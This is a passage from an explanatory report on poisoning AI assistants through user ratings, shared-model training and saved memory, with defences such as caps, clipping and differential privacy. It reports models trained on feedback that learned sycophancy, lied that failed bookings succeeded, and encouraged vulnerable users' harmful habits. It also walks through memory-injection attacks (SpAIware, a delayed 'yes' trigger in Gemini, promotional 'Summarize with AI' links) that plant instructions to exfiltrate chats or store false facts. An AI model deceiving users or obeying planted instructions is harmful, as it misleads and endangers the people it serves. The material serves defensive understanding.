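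A single user's votes can change a shared model, but so far the evidence comes from small models. Hillel and colleagues also included all the attacker's votes in the training data, which a real company might not do. Getting an assistant to volunteer Larkfen's phone number would be one of the harder attacks because the model has to learn something new, while making a coding assistant careless looks much easier.

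### Honest ratings can do harm too

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which around 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

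OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had introduced an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weightings, and it believes that the changes in this update together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In simplified form, the total reward is

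$$R = w_m R_m + w_u R_u$$

where $R_m$ is the main signal, $R_u$ is the users' ratings, and the two $w$'s are their weightings. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users score the flattering one 0.5 higher. Flattery then earns the larger total reward as soon as $w_u$ is more than 0.4 times $w_m$, even though the main signal still favours candour.

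OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. But the company said ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

No attacker was involved, and OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Their approval was weak evidence, because a model that has learned to win people's approval will also win it in a trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It has since promised to add one and to let such problems block a release.

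In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already found a worse problem, which was that a model trained on users' ratings could learn to lie to them. They repeatedly had a language model talk to simulated users and then retrained it on the users' ratings. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

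In another scenario, simulated users asked a chatbot for support with problems such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits, and these users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Averaging the ratings does not prevent this, because a model that can tell users apart can earn a high reward from each group.

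The result resembles an unintended backdoor triggered by signs that a user is susceptible. This chatbot scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training. An assistant with persistent memory might have many signs of a user's susceptibility in its context, and OpenAI noted that memory had made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking scenario it led the trained model to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them about bookings. The users were simulated, and their descriptions made the vulnerable ones unusually easy to identify, although the model also targeted them when the descriptions did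 not call them gullible. The experiment shows that ratings can teach this behaviour, but it did not measure how often this would happen with real people.

### One per cent of the ratings

A small group of attackers can also dominate the ratings on a particular topic. Suppose a provider trains on 1,000,000 rated interactions, and accounts working for Larkfen Helpdesk supply 10,000 of them, or 1%. All 10,000 approve answers that give Larkfen as the support line for Tarnsby Bank. The other 990,000 ratings are honest, but only 2,000 of them concern the bank's support line. The attackers' share of the signal on that topic is

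$$\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000 + 2{,}000} \approx 83\%$$

Honest ratings on unrelated topics, such as recipes and tax advice, do little to correct this, for the same reason that unrelated clean text does little to weaken a backdoor.

Averaging the ratings doesn't solve the problem. Even if all 2,000 honest users voted −1 on Larkfen's number and the attackers voted +1, the average would be about +0.67. In practice, most honest users would see and rate the bank's real number instead. If 90% of them approved, a reward model could learn an approval rate of 90% for the real number and 100% for Larkfen's. More honest ratings of the real number would not lower Larkfen's rate.

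Averaging protects popular topics. With 200,000 honest ratings about the bank's support line, the attackers' share would fall from 83% to under 5%. Training on a random tenth of all the original ratings would cut the number of poisoned examples to about 1,000 but leave the attackers' share at 83%.

Filtering out suspicious ratings helps more, but the filter has to be very good. If it keeps every honest rating, the results are:

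| Attackers' ratings removed | Attackers' ratings left | Attackers' share of the topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 83% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 50% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 33% |
| 99% | 100 | 5% |

Removing honest ratings by mistake also does harm. If a filter removed 90% of the attackers' ratings and half of the honest ones, 1,000 of each would remain. The attackers' share would then be 50%, compared with 33% if the filter had kept every honest rating. Even a small share can be harmful, since 100 poisoned examples were enough to affect the multiple-choice answers about financial news.

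Attackers have an easier job when a reaction is rare. If users leave a Love reaction on 0.1% of 100 million messages, there are 100,000 Loves. Attackers who added 1,000 more would be reacting to only one message in 100,000, but they would supply about 1% of the Loves. Han and colleagues deliberately made those Love examples more common in training.

The provider could also check whether the answers are correct. Comparing the phone number with the one on the bank's own website would expose Larkfen even if every vote for it came from a different account, which a cap on each account's influence would not do. But someone would have to think of checking that bank, and many questions, such as which of two banks gives better service, have no official answer to check.

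## Limiting one user's influence on a shared model

A provider cannot check the facts in every conversation it trains on, so it needs ways to limit how much any one example or person can change the weights. Google uses several of these in Gboard, a phone keyboard whose language models learn from what people type. Gboard shows that some deployed language models still learn from their users.

### Testing what each example does

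After poisoning SpamBayes, Nelson and colleagues proposed judging an email by its effect on the filter instead of its content. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact, trains one copy of the filter on 20 ordinary messages and another on the same 20 plus the suspect email. Both copies then sort 50 test messages. After five comparisons with different messages, the operator discards the email if it caused too many extra mistakes.

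In a small trial, each dictionary-attack email made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam added at most 4.4 mistakes. A threshold between those figures separated all the attack emails from the ordinary spam. But the method missed emails aimed at one future message, because that message was not in the test set. It would also miss Larkfen's ratings unless the test set included a question about Tarnsby Bank.

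Another problem is the amount of computation required. Ten short training runs per email are practical for a filter that counts words, but no provider could do that many for each of a million conversations with a large language model. A provider could test conversations in batches, but Clarke and colleagues found that a batch can look harmless on its own and still create a backdoor when combined with clean data.

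### Judging users by everything they send

People who send one bad example often send more, so a provider can use a user's other messages to help judge each example. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages on about ten labelled examples from each of a set of simulated users. Half the users were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

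To find the wrong labels, the researchers divided the data into several parts. For each part, they trained a model on the others and compared its predictions with the users' labels. One filter removed every example where the two disagreed, another removed all the examples from users who disagreed with the model too often, and a third did both. A softer method gave each example the score

$$s = \alpha\, t + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{t}$$

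where $t$ is the probability that the model gave to the user's label, $\bar{t}$ is the average of that probability over the user's other examples, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.5$ and a doubtful label has $t = 0.6$. It scores 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.4 if they average 0.2.

The table shows the finished classifier's error rate. "Gaslight" trolls sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled all of them safe.

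| Method | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 8% | 5% |

Removing both worked best against ordinary trolls. It caught 83% of their bad examples, but nearly half of the examples it removed were good. Removing whole users discarded too much good data, since even these trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly.

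Every filter did worse against gaslight trolls than no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because nobody had labelled such messages correctly, so the checking models had no correct labels to compare with the trolls' labels. Larkfen's accounts would have a similar advantage if few honest users had rated answers about the bank.

The training sets contained only 200 examples, so these percentages are weak evidence about a large assistant. But the researchers also tested the combined score on 527 messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3, and it again identified bad messages more accurately than a score based on each message alone.

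### Caps, clipping and Google's keyboard

A provider can also limit every user's influence without deciding who is honest. Suppose Larkfen's 10,000 ratings came from 100 accounts, and honest users gave 2,000 ratings on the same topic. A cap of five ratings per account would leave Larkfen with 500 and cut its share from 83% to 20%. All the honest ratings would still count if no honest user had given more than five.

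Google's Gboard keyboard limits how often a phone contributes to the shared model and how much each contribution can change it. It uses federated learning, in which many devices help train a model without giving the provider their data in readable form. Google had a working trial of federated learning in Gboard in 2017 and added formal privacy guarantees in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024).

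Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, explain how the training worked at that time. Google first trained a small model on public web pages. In each round, its server sent the current weights to about 6,500 phones that were charging and had an unmetered connection. Each phone trained the model briefly on its owner's typing and calculated an update $u_i$, the difference between the new weights and the ones it had received. The phone then clipped the update:

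$$u_i' = u_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right)$$

Here $\lVert u_i \rVert$ is the update's length, which measures how much it changes the weights overall, and $C$ is the maximum length allowed. If $C$ is 5, clipping shrinks an update of length 20 to a quarter of its length without changing its direction, and leaves an update of length 3 unchanged.

The server added up the clipped updates from $m$ phones, added random noise and applied the average. In simplified form,

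$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i' + \text{noise}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is again the step size. With $C = 5$, the noise had a standard deviation of 35 in any direction, seven times the most that one phone could contribute. But 6,500 phones whose updates all pointed the same way could contribute up to 32,500. The model could therefore learn a phrase that many people typed, while the noise hid anything that only one person typed. Google's actual algorithm adds the noise to the running total over all rounds.

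Training took between 430 and 3,600 rounds, depending on the language and the feature. After a phone took part in a round, a timer kept it out of training for two to six days, so no phone joined more than eight rounds. Google then compared each new model with the old one on live users. By 2023 it had launched more than twenty models this way, with about 2 to 6 million weights each.

By July 2025, every Gboard language model trained on user data had these privacy guarantees, according to *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025). Google's larger proofreading model instead trains on artificial examples, and small models trained on users' typing help choose the realistic ones.

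Google's *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) predicted a larger role for trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the server's operator should not be able to look into. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting system. Phones now encrypt their training data and upload it, and only programs that Google has published in a public log can decrypt it, inside the sealed hardware. The common explanation that the data never leaves the phone is therefore out of date for models trained this way.

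Collecting the uploads first lets Google spread each phone's contributions evenly. In a 5,000-round training run for English, the new system used each phone at most three times, compared with up to eight in the old one. Training took three weeks instead of two months. In a live test with 3.5 million devices per group, people typed as fast with the new model as with the existing one and corrected about as many words.

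The change should also help against poisoning, though Daly and colleagues present it mainly as a gain in privacy and efficiency. In the old system the phone clipped its own update, so an attacker who controlled the phone could skip that step. Some models also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so Google could not inspect individual ones. In the new system the published program clips the updates on the server, so an attacker can still upload false typing data but cannot skip the clipping.

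Gboard learns by batch retraining, and its models are far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The largest model Google has trained on the new system has 10 million weights.

### Averages that ignore outliers

Clipping shortens an extreme update but still counts it. Robust averages discount updates that look unusual. Suppose nine phones send updates that would each raise a weight by 0.1, and a tenth phone sends one that would raise it by 50. The plain average is 5.09, but the median is 0.1. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives 0.1. Another method, Krum, compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours.

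A method that discards unusual updates to block attacks may also discard updates from honest users who write in a regional dialect. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods on an image-recognition task with 1,000 participants and no attacker. The model reached an accuracy of 86.6% with plain averaging, clipping or a trimmed mean, 84.2% with the median, and 46.9% with Krum.

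The researchers, two of whom worked at Google, argued that earlier studies had exaggerated the danger by assuming that attackers controlled 20% to 50% of the participants. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. They considered 0.1% of participants a realistic maximum for attackers who only falsify the data on a device, and 0.01% for those who break into devices and rewrite the updates.

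At those levels, false data reduced the image model's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points under plain averaging. Rewritten updates were more harmful, reducing accuracy on a handwriting task from 83.4% to 73.4%. With clipping or another robust method, accuracy usually fell by less than one point even when 1% of participants were malicious. Capping how much data each device could contribute also worked very well against false data, because attackers could no longer load one device with a hundred times the normal amount.

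These results are good evidence that simple limits can protect a model's overall accuracy. But Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks meant to make the model worse at everything. A backdoor can be harder to stop, because attackers can spread it over many updates of normal length. The researchers also assumed that the provider had already kept out fake accounts.

### The guarantee from differential privacy

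Together, clipping and noise can provide differential privacy, a guarantee that the finished model would have been nearly as likely to turn out the same way without any one record in the data. If $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one record, and $M$ is the training procedure, then for every set $S$ of possible models

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

In differential privacy, a smaller $\varepsilon$ means that one record can affect the model less. The rule exists to protect privacy, but it also limits attackers, because if nobody can tell from the model whether a record was present, that record cannot have changed the model much.

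Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a limit on poisoning. They define an attack cost $J$, which measures how far the model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. The attacker tries to reduce it by changing $k$ records. Each change can divide the cost by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so after $k$ changes

$$J(D') \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D)$$

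as long as the cost is never negative. Suppose that $J$ is the probability that a newly trained model gives Tarnsby Bank's real number, which is 90% without an attack. Ma and colleagues also prove a matching limit for outcomes the attacker wants to make more likely, such as an answer that names Larkfen, which might start at 0.1%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limits are:

| Records changed | Largest factor | Lowest chance of the real number | Highest chance of Larkfen |
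|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 81% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 33% | 0.27% |
| 50 | 148 | 0.6% | 15% |
| 100 | 22,000 | 0.004% | No limit |

The guarantee is useful against ten attackers but nearly worthless against a hundred. It holds no matter what the attackers write, unlike the protection from any content filter. But it limits only the worst-case damage, and real attacks may do much less. Ma and colleagues tested their own attacks on simple classifiers and found that changing more records increased the damage, though it stayed well below the guaranteed limit. They could not tell whether better attacks would have come closer.

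The limit on one user's influence depends on what counts as a record. If each message is a record, a user who sends 500 messages controls 500 records, and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the largest factor by which they could change the probability of any outcome is $e^{50}$, a number with 22 digits. A record must therefore cover everything one user contributes. Google counts everything on one device as a single record, so someone with two phones has two records.

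Gboard's values of $\varepsilon$ are also much larger than 0.1. In 2023 they ranged from 4.49 to 13.69, so even for a single device the formula allowed a factor of between about 89 and 880,000. Google's guarantee is slightly weaker than the one in the formula, because it allows a tiny probability of exceeding the limit. In practice a phone could not have had that much influence, because Google clipped its updates and mixed them with thousands of others. Those steps provide the protection against poisoning, and the formal guarantee adds little. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would require more noise or many more participants, and more noise would make the model learn less.

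### One person with many accounts

Limits on each user fail if one person can pose as many users, a tactic security researchers call a Sybil attack. In the Larkfen example, 100 accounts submitted 10,000 ratings, and a cap of five per account reduced these to 500. If the same ratings had come from 2,000 accounts, five from each, the cap would have removed none.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, estimated what this might cost. They assumed that an attacker could buy control of a device for $1, and that only one device in a hundred would have the right app and real data. A fake participant would therefore cost $1, and control of a genuine one $100. They then attacked an image-recognition model trained by about 1,000 honest participants.

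| Attack on a model that used the median | Cost | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake participants | $112 | 49.0% |
| 100 hijacked genuine participants | $10,000 | 33.1% |
| 1 hijacked and 249 fake participants | $250 | 13.3% |

Without an attack, the median reached 84.2% accuracy in a similar test by Shejwalkar and colleagues, and random guessing would give 10%. The fake participants in the cheap mixed attack used artificial images modelled on data from the one hijacked device, which made their updates more damaging. With clipping, accuracy fell to 52.5% after the $112 attack, little better than with the median.

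The prices are assumptions, and Mozaffari and colleagues accept that flooding Gboard with fake phones would be hard. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a physical phone costs about $25, and the attacker would also have to get past Android's security checks. An assistant that lets people sign up with only an email address is easier to flood. With a cap of five examples per account, 50 accounts could supply 250 examples, as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor.

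A provider can look for accounts that behave alike. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence that reduces the influence of participants whose updates are unusually similar, since fake accounts with one owner usually share a goal. An attacker can respond by varying the updates, and the defence can also reduce the influence of honest users who are similar, such as colleagues who all ask about the same software.

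Operators can also make accounts harder to obtain or slower to gain influence. According to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), some systems verify identities or limit how many new participants can join in each round. These measures slow an attacker down, but they also delay learning from honest newcomers, and a patient attacker can create accounts months in advance.

### Tests, gradual release and rollback

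Some poison will get through these limits, and the provider then has to find it in the finished model. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) studied language models that several organisations fine-tune together. Malicious participants replaced their data with automatically generated harmful examples, and the server could hardly distinguish their updates from honest ones. The proposed defence repairs the model at the end of training by fine-tuning it on safe examples it has generated. This can restore a model's refusals, but it would not correct a false phone number that nobody knew about.

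Tests of overall quality have a similar weakness. Gboard's live tests measure typing speed and how often people change a word, so they would probably miss one bad suggestion after a rare phrase. Even general damage can go unnoticed if it is small. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a provider with no clean model for comparison may believe 80% accuracy is the best it can achieve, when 85% was possible.

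In a staged rollout, the provider gives the new checkpoint to a small share of users first. Suppose these users have a million conversations, and in one of every 100,000 the user asks for Tarnsby Bank's support line. Ten people will receive Larkfen's number. If one of them notices and complains, the provider may well dismiss the complaint as an ordinary mistake. A staged rollout is much better at finding changes that affect many conversations, like GPT-4o's flattery.

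If the provider discovers the poisoning, it can quickly return to an earlier checkpoint. But the next version will learn from the poisoned examples again unless someone removes them from the stored data. A company that keeps readable conversations and records who sent them can trace the bad examples to particular accounts, then delete everything those accounts contributed. Google's protections for Gboard users make this much harder, because its staff cannot read the uploads, and the decryption keys expire.

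## How assistants remember users, and how false memories get in

Caps, clipping and release tests protect weights that many people share. An attacker who wants to mislead one person can bypass these protections by getting a false note into that person's saved memory. This requires no training or fake accounts, and the note can take effect in the person's next conversation.

### From a remark to a later answer

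Suppose a user asks an assistant for a dinner idea and mentions being vegetarian. The remark can affect a recipe next month only if something first selects it for saving. The user may tell the assistant to remember it, the model may select it during the chat as likely to be useful later, or a background process may pick it out of old conversations.

The assistant then writes a note. The model often does this through a memory tool, producing a request to save some text, which the software carries out. The software may also merge the note with older ones. Memory Bank, a Google Cloud service for agent developers, uses Gemini to combine new information with existing memories and resolve contradictions. This keeps the memories current, but if a false note contradicts a true one, the merge may keep the false note and delete the true one, which was the only sign of the error.

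The software then stores the note. Microsoft keeps Copilot's memories in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, while OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, writes its memories to text files in its workspace folder.

When a new conversation starts, the software can retrieve all the notes or search for the relevant ones. To search by meaning, it converts the new request $x$ and each note $m$ into lists of numbers called embeddings, $e(x)$ and $e(m)$, and compares them. A common measure is

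$$\text{sim}(x, m) = \frac{e(x) \cdot e(m)}{\lVert e(x) \rVert \, \lVert e(m) \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. "I've lost my card, who do I call?" might score 0.7 against a note about Tarnsby Bank's support line and 0.1 against the note about vegetarian food, so the software would load only the note about the bank. OpenClaw can combine this kind of search with keyword matching, which is better at finding exact terms such as ID numbers.

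Finally, the software places the retrieved notes in the model's context. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use a remembered location or diet to word a web search. A false memory can therefore affect what an assistant looks up as well as what it writes.

### Facts, summaries, databases and files

Assistants store memories in several forms, and many combine them. ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024 as a list of separate facts. ChatGPT added to the list during conversations, mostly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The saved facts also went out of date, so ChatGPT might act as if a user were still in Singapore long after their trip had ended.

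In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on many past chats and selects what to keep. In June 2026 OpenAI began releasing a version that could replace the list of facts rather than supplement it. The company judges the new memory by whether ChatGPT recalls facts about users, follows their preferences and keeps up with changes. An assistant that does well on these tests uses true memories well, but a false one may also mislead it more easily.

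A false claim about Larkfen Helpdesk would be a single line in a list of saved facts, and the user could delete it. In a summary, it might become half a sentence about the user's banking. It might also disappear when the software next revised the summary, while entries in a fixed list rarely disappear.

Claude's older memory summarized a user's chats into one text every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the current version saves separate topics as short files during the chat. The files are easier to check than one long summary, but a false entry can now affect the next conversation rather than only those after the daily update.

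A searchable database can hold far more than a list or a summary, including whole conversations. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can draw from a user's chat history. Nobody is likely to read all of it, so a false claim could go unnoticed until a similar request led the software to retrieve it.

OpenClaw keeps its memories in plain text files. MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, USER.md holds the owner's preferences, and dated files hold daily notes. OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md and USER.md at the start of a session, and can also load the notes from that day and the day before. The agent has to search for anything older. A false line in MEMORY.md therefore reaches the model in every new session, unless the file has grown so long that OpenClaw loads a shortened copy without that line. A false line in an older daily note reaches the model only if the agent's search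 finds it.

OpenClaw writes preferences in USER.md as commands, with the date it observed them. This probably helps the model follow them, but a false entry would look like an order from the owner. A false command can also do more harm than a false fact, because it can change how the model handles every task, not just those that involve one subject.

### What five assistants save, and what users can see

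The companies give the details in their help pages, including Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Microsoft's guide to managing Copilot's memory.

| Assistant | What it saves or infers by itself | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary that it keeps updating from past chats and other sources | An overview that may omit details, and some of the sources behind an answer |
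| Claude | Topics that come up in chats, excluding sensitive ones by default | The text of every saved topic |
| Gemini | Insights from past chats | Past chats, and a list of information that the user asked it to save |
| Copilot | Details that it notices, after asking the user, and inferences from past chats | A list of saved memories, and a notice when it saves one on request |
| OpenClaw | Daily notes, lasting facts and preferences | All the memory files |

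Users who check for false memories can find them most easily in Claude and OpenClaw. ChatGPT users can still switch to the older list of saved facts where that option is available, but they lose the improved memory if they do.

Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts and off for Team and Enterprise accounts. Claude saves information about subjects such as health, religion and politics only if the user allows it, and it shows a notice each time it does. It never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status. These rules limit what a thief could learn from the memory, but they would not stop Claude from saving a false phone number for a bank.

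Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalize its answers. Google turned on learning from past chats by default when it released the feature in Canada. Users can also give Gemini information to keep, and an answer that uses it usually lists "Your saved info" among its sources. The label is sometimes wrong, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, so a saved entry may have influenced an answer even if the label is missing.

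A Microsoft help page last updated in February 2026 says that Copilot automatically saves key information from chats, but a newer guide says that it asks first. Microsoft may have changed the product, or the two pages may describe different versions. Asking first lets the user refuse a planted memory, but Copilot asks only about details it notices by itself. If a message tells Copilot to remember something, it saves the information and then shows a notice. An attacker who can make such a request look like the user's own can therefore plant a memory without Copilot asking first.

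Deleting the chat in which a user opened a suspicious document doesn't always remove what the assistant learned from it. Gemini stops using a deleted chat for personalization, but any information it saved as a separate entry stays until the user deletes that too. Saved memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot also remain after the user deletes the chat they came from. If a Copilot user turns off personalization from chat history, Microsoft deletes the inferences, but Copilot restores them if the user turns the setting back on within 30 days.

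Companies that use Copilot have limited control over its memory. Administrators can search for and delete employees' saved memories, and they can turn the feature off, but they can't restrict what kinds of information it saves. A company's rule to delete chats after three months doesn't apply to memories. The audit log doesn't record changes to memories, so an investigator who found a false one couldn't use the log to learn when it was added.

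### SpAIware: a memory that leaked later chats

In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that text on a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue, not a security one. A month later, Rehberger sent the company a demonstration that used a planted memory to steal the user's conversations. He describes it in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

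The attack began when a user of ChatGPT's Mac app asked it to read a web page or document that the attacker had prepared. Hidden instructions in the text made ChatGPT save a memory, which was an instruction to include an image from the attacker's server in its answers and to put the conversation into the image's web address. When the app requested the image, the attacker's server received the user's message and ChatGPT's reply. The image could be invisible, so the user might not notice anything.

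ChatGPT treated a stranger's text as a request from the account's owner to save something. The app also used the image addresses the model produced without checking them. Rehberger had reported this weakness in April 2023, before ChatGPT had a memory. OpenAI introduced a safety check for web addresses that December, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. The Mac and Android apps came out the following year with the same weakness.

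Memory made the old weakness much more serious because the leak no longer ended with the chat in which ChatGPT read the hostile page. The planted memory put the attacker's instruction into the context $c$ of every new conversation, including those unrelated to the page. Rehberger added that an attacker could, in principle, use the same connection to send new instructions later.

In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the Mac app by blocking the images the attack used to send out conversations. Hostile pages could no longer use this method to read a person's later chats, but Rehberger noted when he published the attack that web pages and documents could still plant memories in ChatGPT, which could include false information about that person. His post demonstrates the attack and doesn't report any real victims.

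### A false memory that waited for a "yes"

Google had tried to prevent this kind of planting in Gemini. While processing untrusted material, Gemini generally would not use certain sensitive tools, apparently including the one that saves memories. Rehberger got around the restriction by delaying the save until the user's next message, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025).

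Rehberger prepared a document about Albert Einstein with hidden instructions in it. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini wrote a normal one but added a condition from the document that if the user replied with a common word such as "yes", Gemini should save some false facts. The summary ended by offering to tell the user more about Einstein, and a user who accepted triggered the save. Gemini then saved to its memory that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. When Rehberger asked Gemini about his age, it gave the false age.

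The "yes" came from the user, but Gemini misinterpreted what the user was agreeing to. Its restriction seems to have applied only while it was handling untrusted material. When the user replied, Gemini had finished reading that material, but the attacker's condition was still in the context. Checking only where the latest message came from is not enough, because a model's answer depends on the whole context.

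Rehberger had described the method a year earlier in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, where he called the underlying weakness a "confused deputy" problem. This is an old computer security term for a program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Gemini was allowed to save memories for its user and the document's author was not, so the author used the document to get Gemini to save them.

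Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024. Google judged its likelihood and impact to be low but left open the possibility of a fix. He had no fix to report when he published. According to Techzine, Google had responded to his earlier data-theft demonstrations by restricting the links that Gemini could display, but had not solved the problem of delayed instructions. Both companies had therefore put more effort into preventing data theft than preventing false memories.

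Google's rating is defensible. The attacker has to get a particular person to open a document and then continue the conversation, Gemini shows a notice with a link when it saves something, and a false age does little harm. But Rehberger chose a false age to keep the demonstration harmless, and the same method could save a false support line or a bad rule about money. The harm also depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Claude now shares one memory between ordinary chats and Cowork, which carries out tasks for the user, so a false note could affect a budget or an email as well as an answer.

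### Companies that want assistants to remember them

Memory injection has moved beyond demonstrations by researchers. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons for it, a practice Microsoft calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Many assistants let a web link fill in a message in advance, so a company can follow the user's request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company, or even to recommend it first.

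Microsoft found the links by examining web addresses in email traffic over 60 days. It reported over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries in its introduction, but 50 distinct examples in its more detailed account. The companies were all real businesses, not criminal groups, in areas including finance, health, law and software, and one was a security vendor. Some of the prompts were meant to save complete advertising copy.

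This method takes very little skill to use. Microsoft traced it to freely available tools, including a software package called CiteMET that supplies ready-made code for the buttons. The tools' makers advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Website owners have long used similar tricks to rank higher in search results, but a saved memory carries over into the user's later conversations.

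In these cases, the assistant trusts the message because it appears to come from the user. The SpAIware page and the Einstein document were material for the assistant to read, so the assistant's developer could at least try to separate them from the user's instructions. A pre-filled message appears in the user's own text box after they click a button. The user wanted a summary, but did not write the request to remember the company and may never have read it.

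Microsoft counted attempts by real companies, but it gives no figures for how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the request, or how often an answer changed. In its demonstration with a fictional website, an assistant saved the site in its memories as a trusted source. Microsoft's story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider after clicking such a link is a fictional example. Microsoft also says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in Copilot.

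The number of people affected could be much smaller than the number who see a button. If 10,000 people saw one, 2% clicked it, half of their assistants saved the note, and a tenth of those users later asked a question that made the assistant load the note, the company would have a chance to influence ten people. These rates are made up, and the real ones can't be calculated from Microsoft's data. But a button costs almost nothing to add, so a company might try it even for ten people.

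The sample also doesn't show how common the practice is. Microsoft looked at links in emails, so it would have missed buttons on websites that nobody emailed, but 50 examples are very few compared with all the links people send. The finding is good evidence that legitimate companies are trying to plant memories, but it shows little about how much they have changed what assistants recommend.

Many websites that ask assistants to trust the whole site have comment sections or forums. Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to trust such a site might also trust a stranger's comment on it, even if the site's owner did not intend this. Larkfen could then post its phone number under an article on a financial site that the user's assistant already treats as authoritative, and would not need to persuade the assistant to save anything about Larkfen.

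### New routes into memory

Researchers have continued to find ways to plant memories in ChatGPT. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack in which a user shared a file containing instructions that looked legitimate. ChatGPT saved the instructions to memory and from then on carried out the attacker's task before answering each question. In the demonstration, the researchers used this to leak sensitive data through OpenAI's own servers and through images. OpenAI's 2024 fix had blocked one way of leaking data, but a malicious file could still plant memories, and Radware found other ways to leak the data.

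Similar warnings continued in 2026. Pal (2026), in *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*, reported on GhostWriter, a research attack that plants false memories in agents and influences their later actions. In August, the security company Forcepoint described how hidden text on a web page could become a "fact" that an agent uses weeks later in an unrelated task, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. This was a threat model, an analysis of what an attacker could do, not a report of an attack on real users. In November, O'Flaherty (2026) wrote about the risk to businesses in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*.

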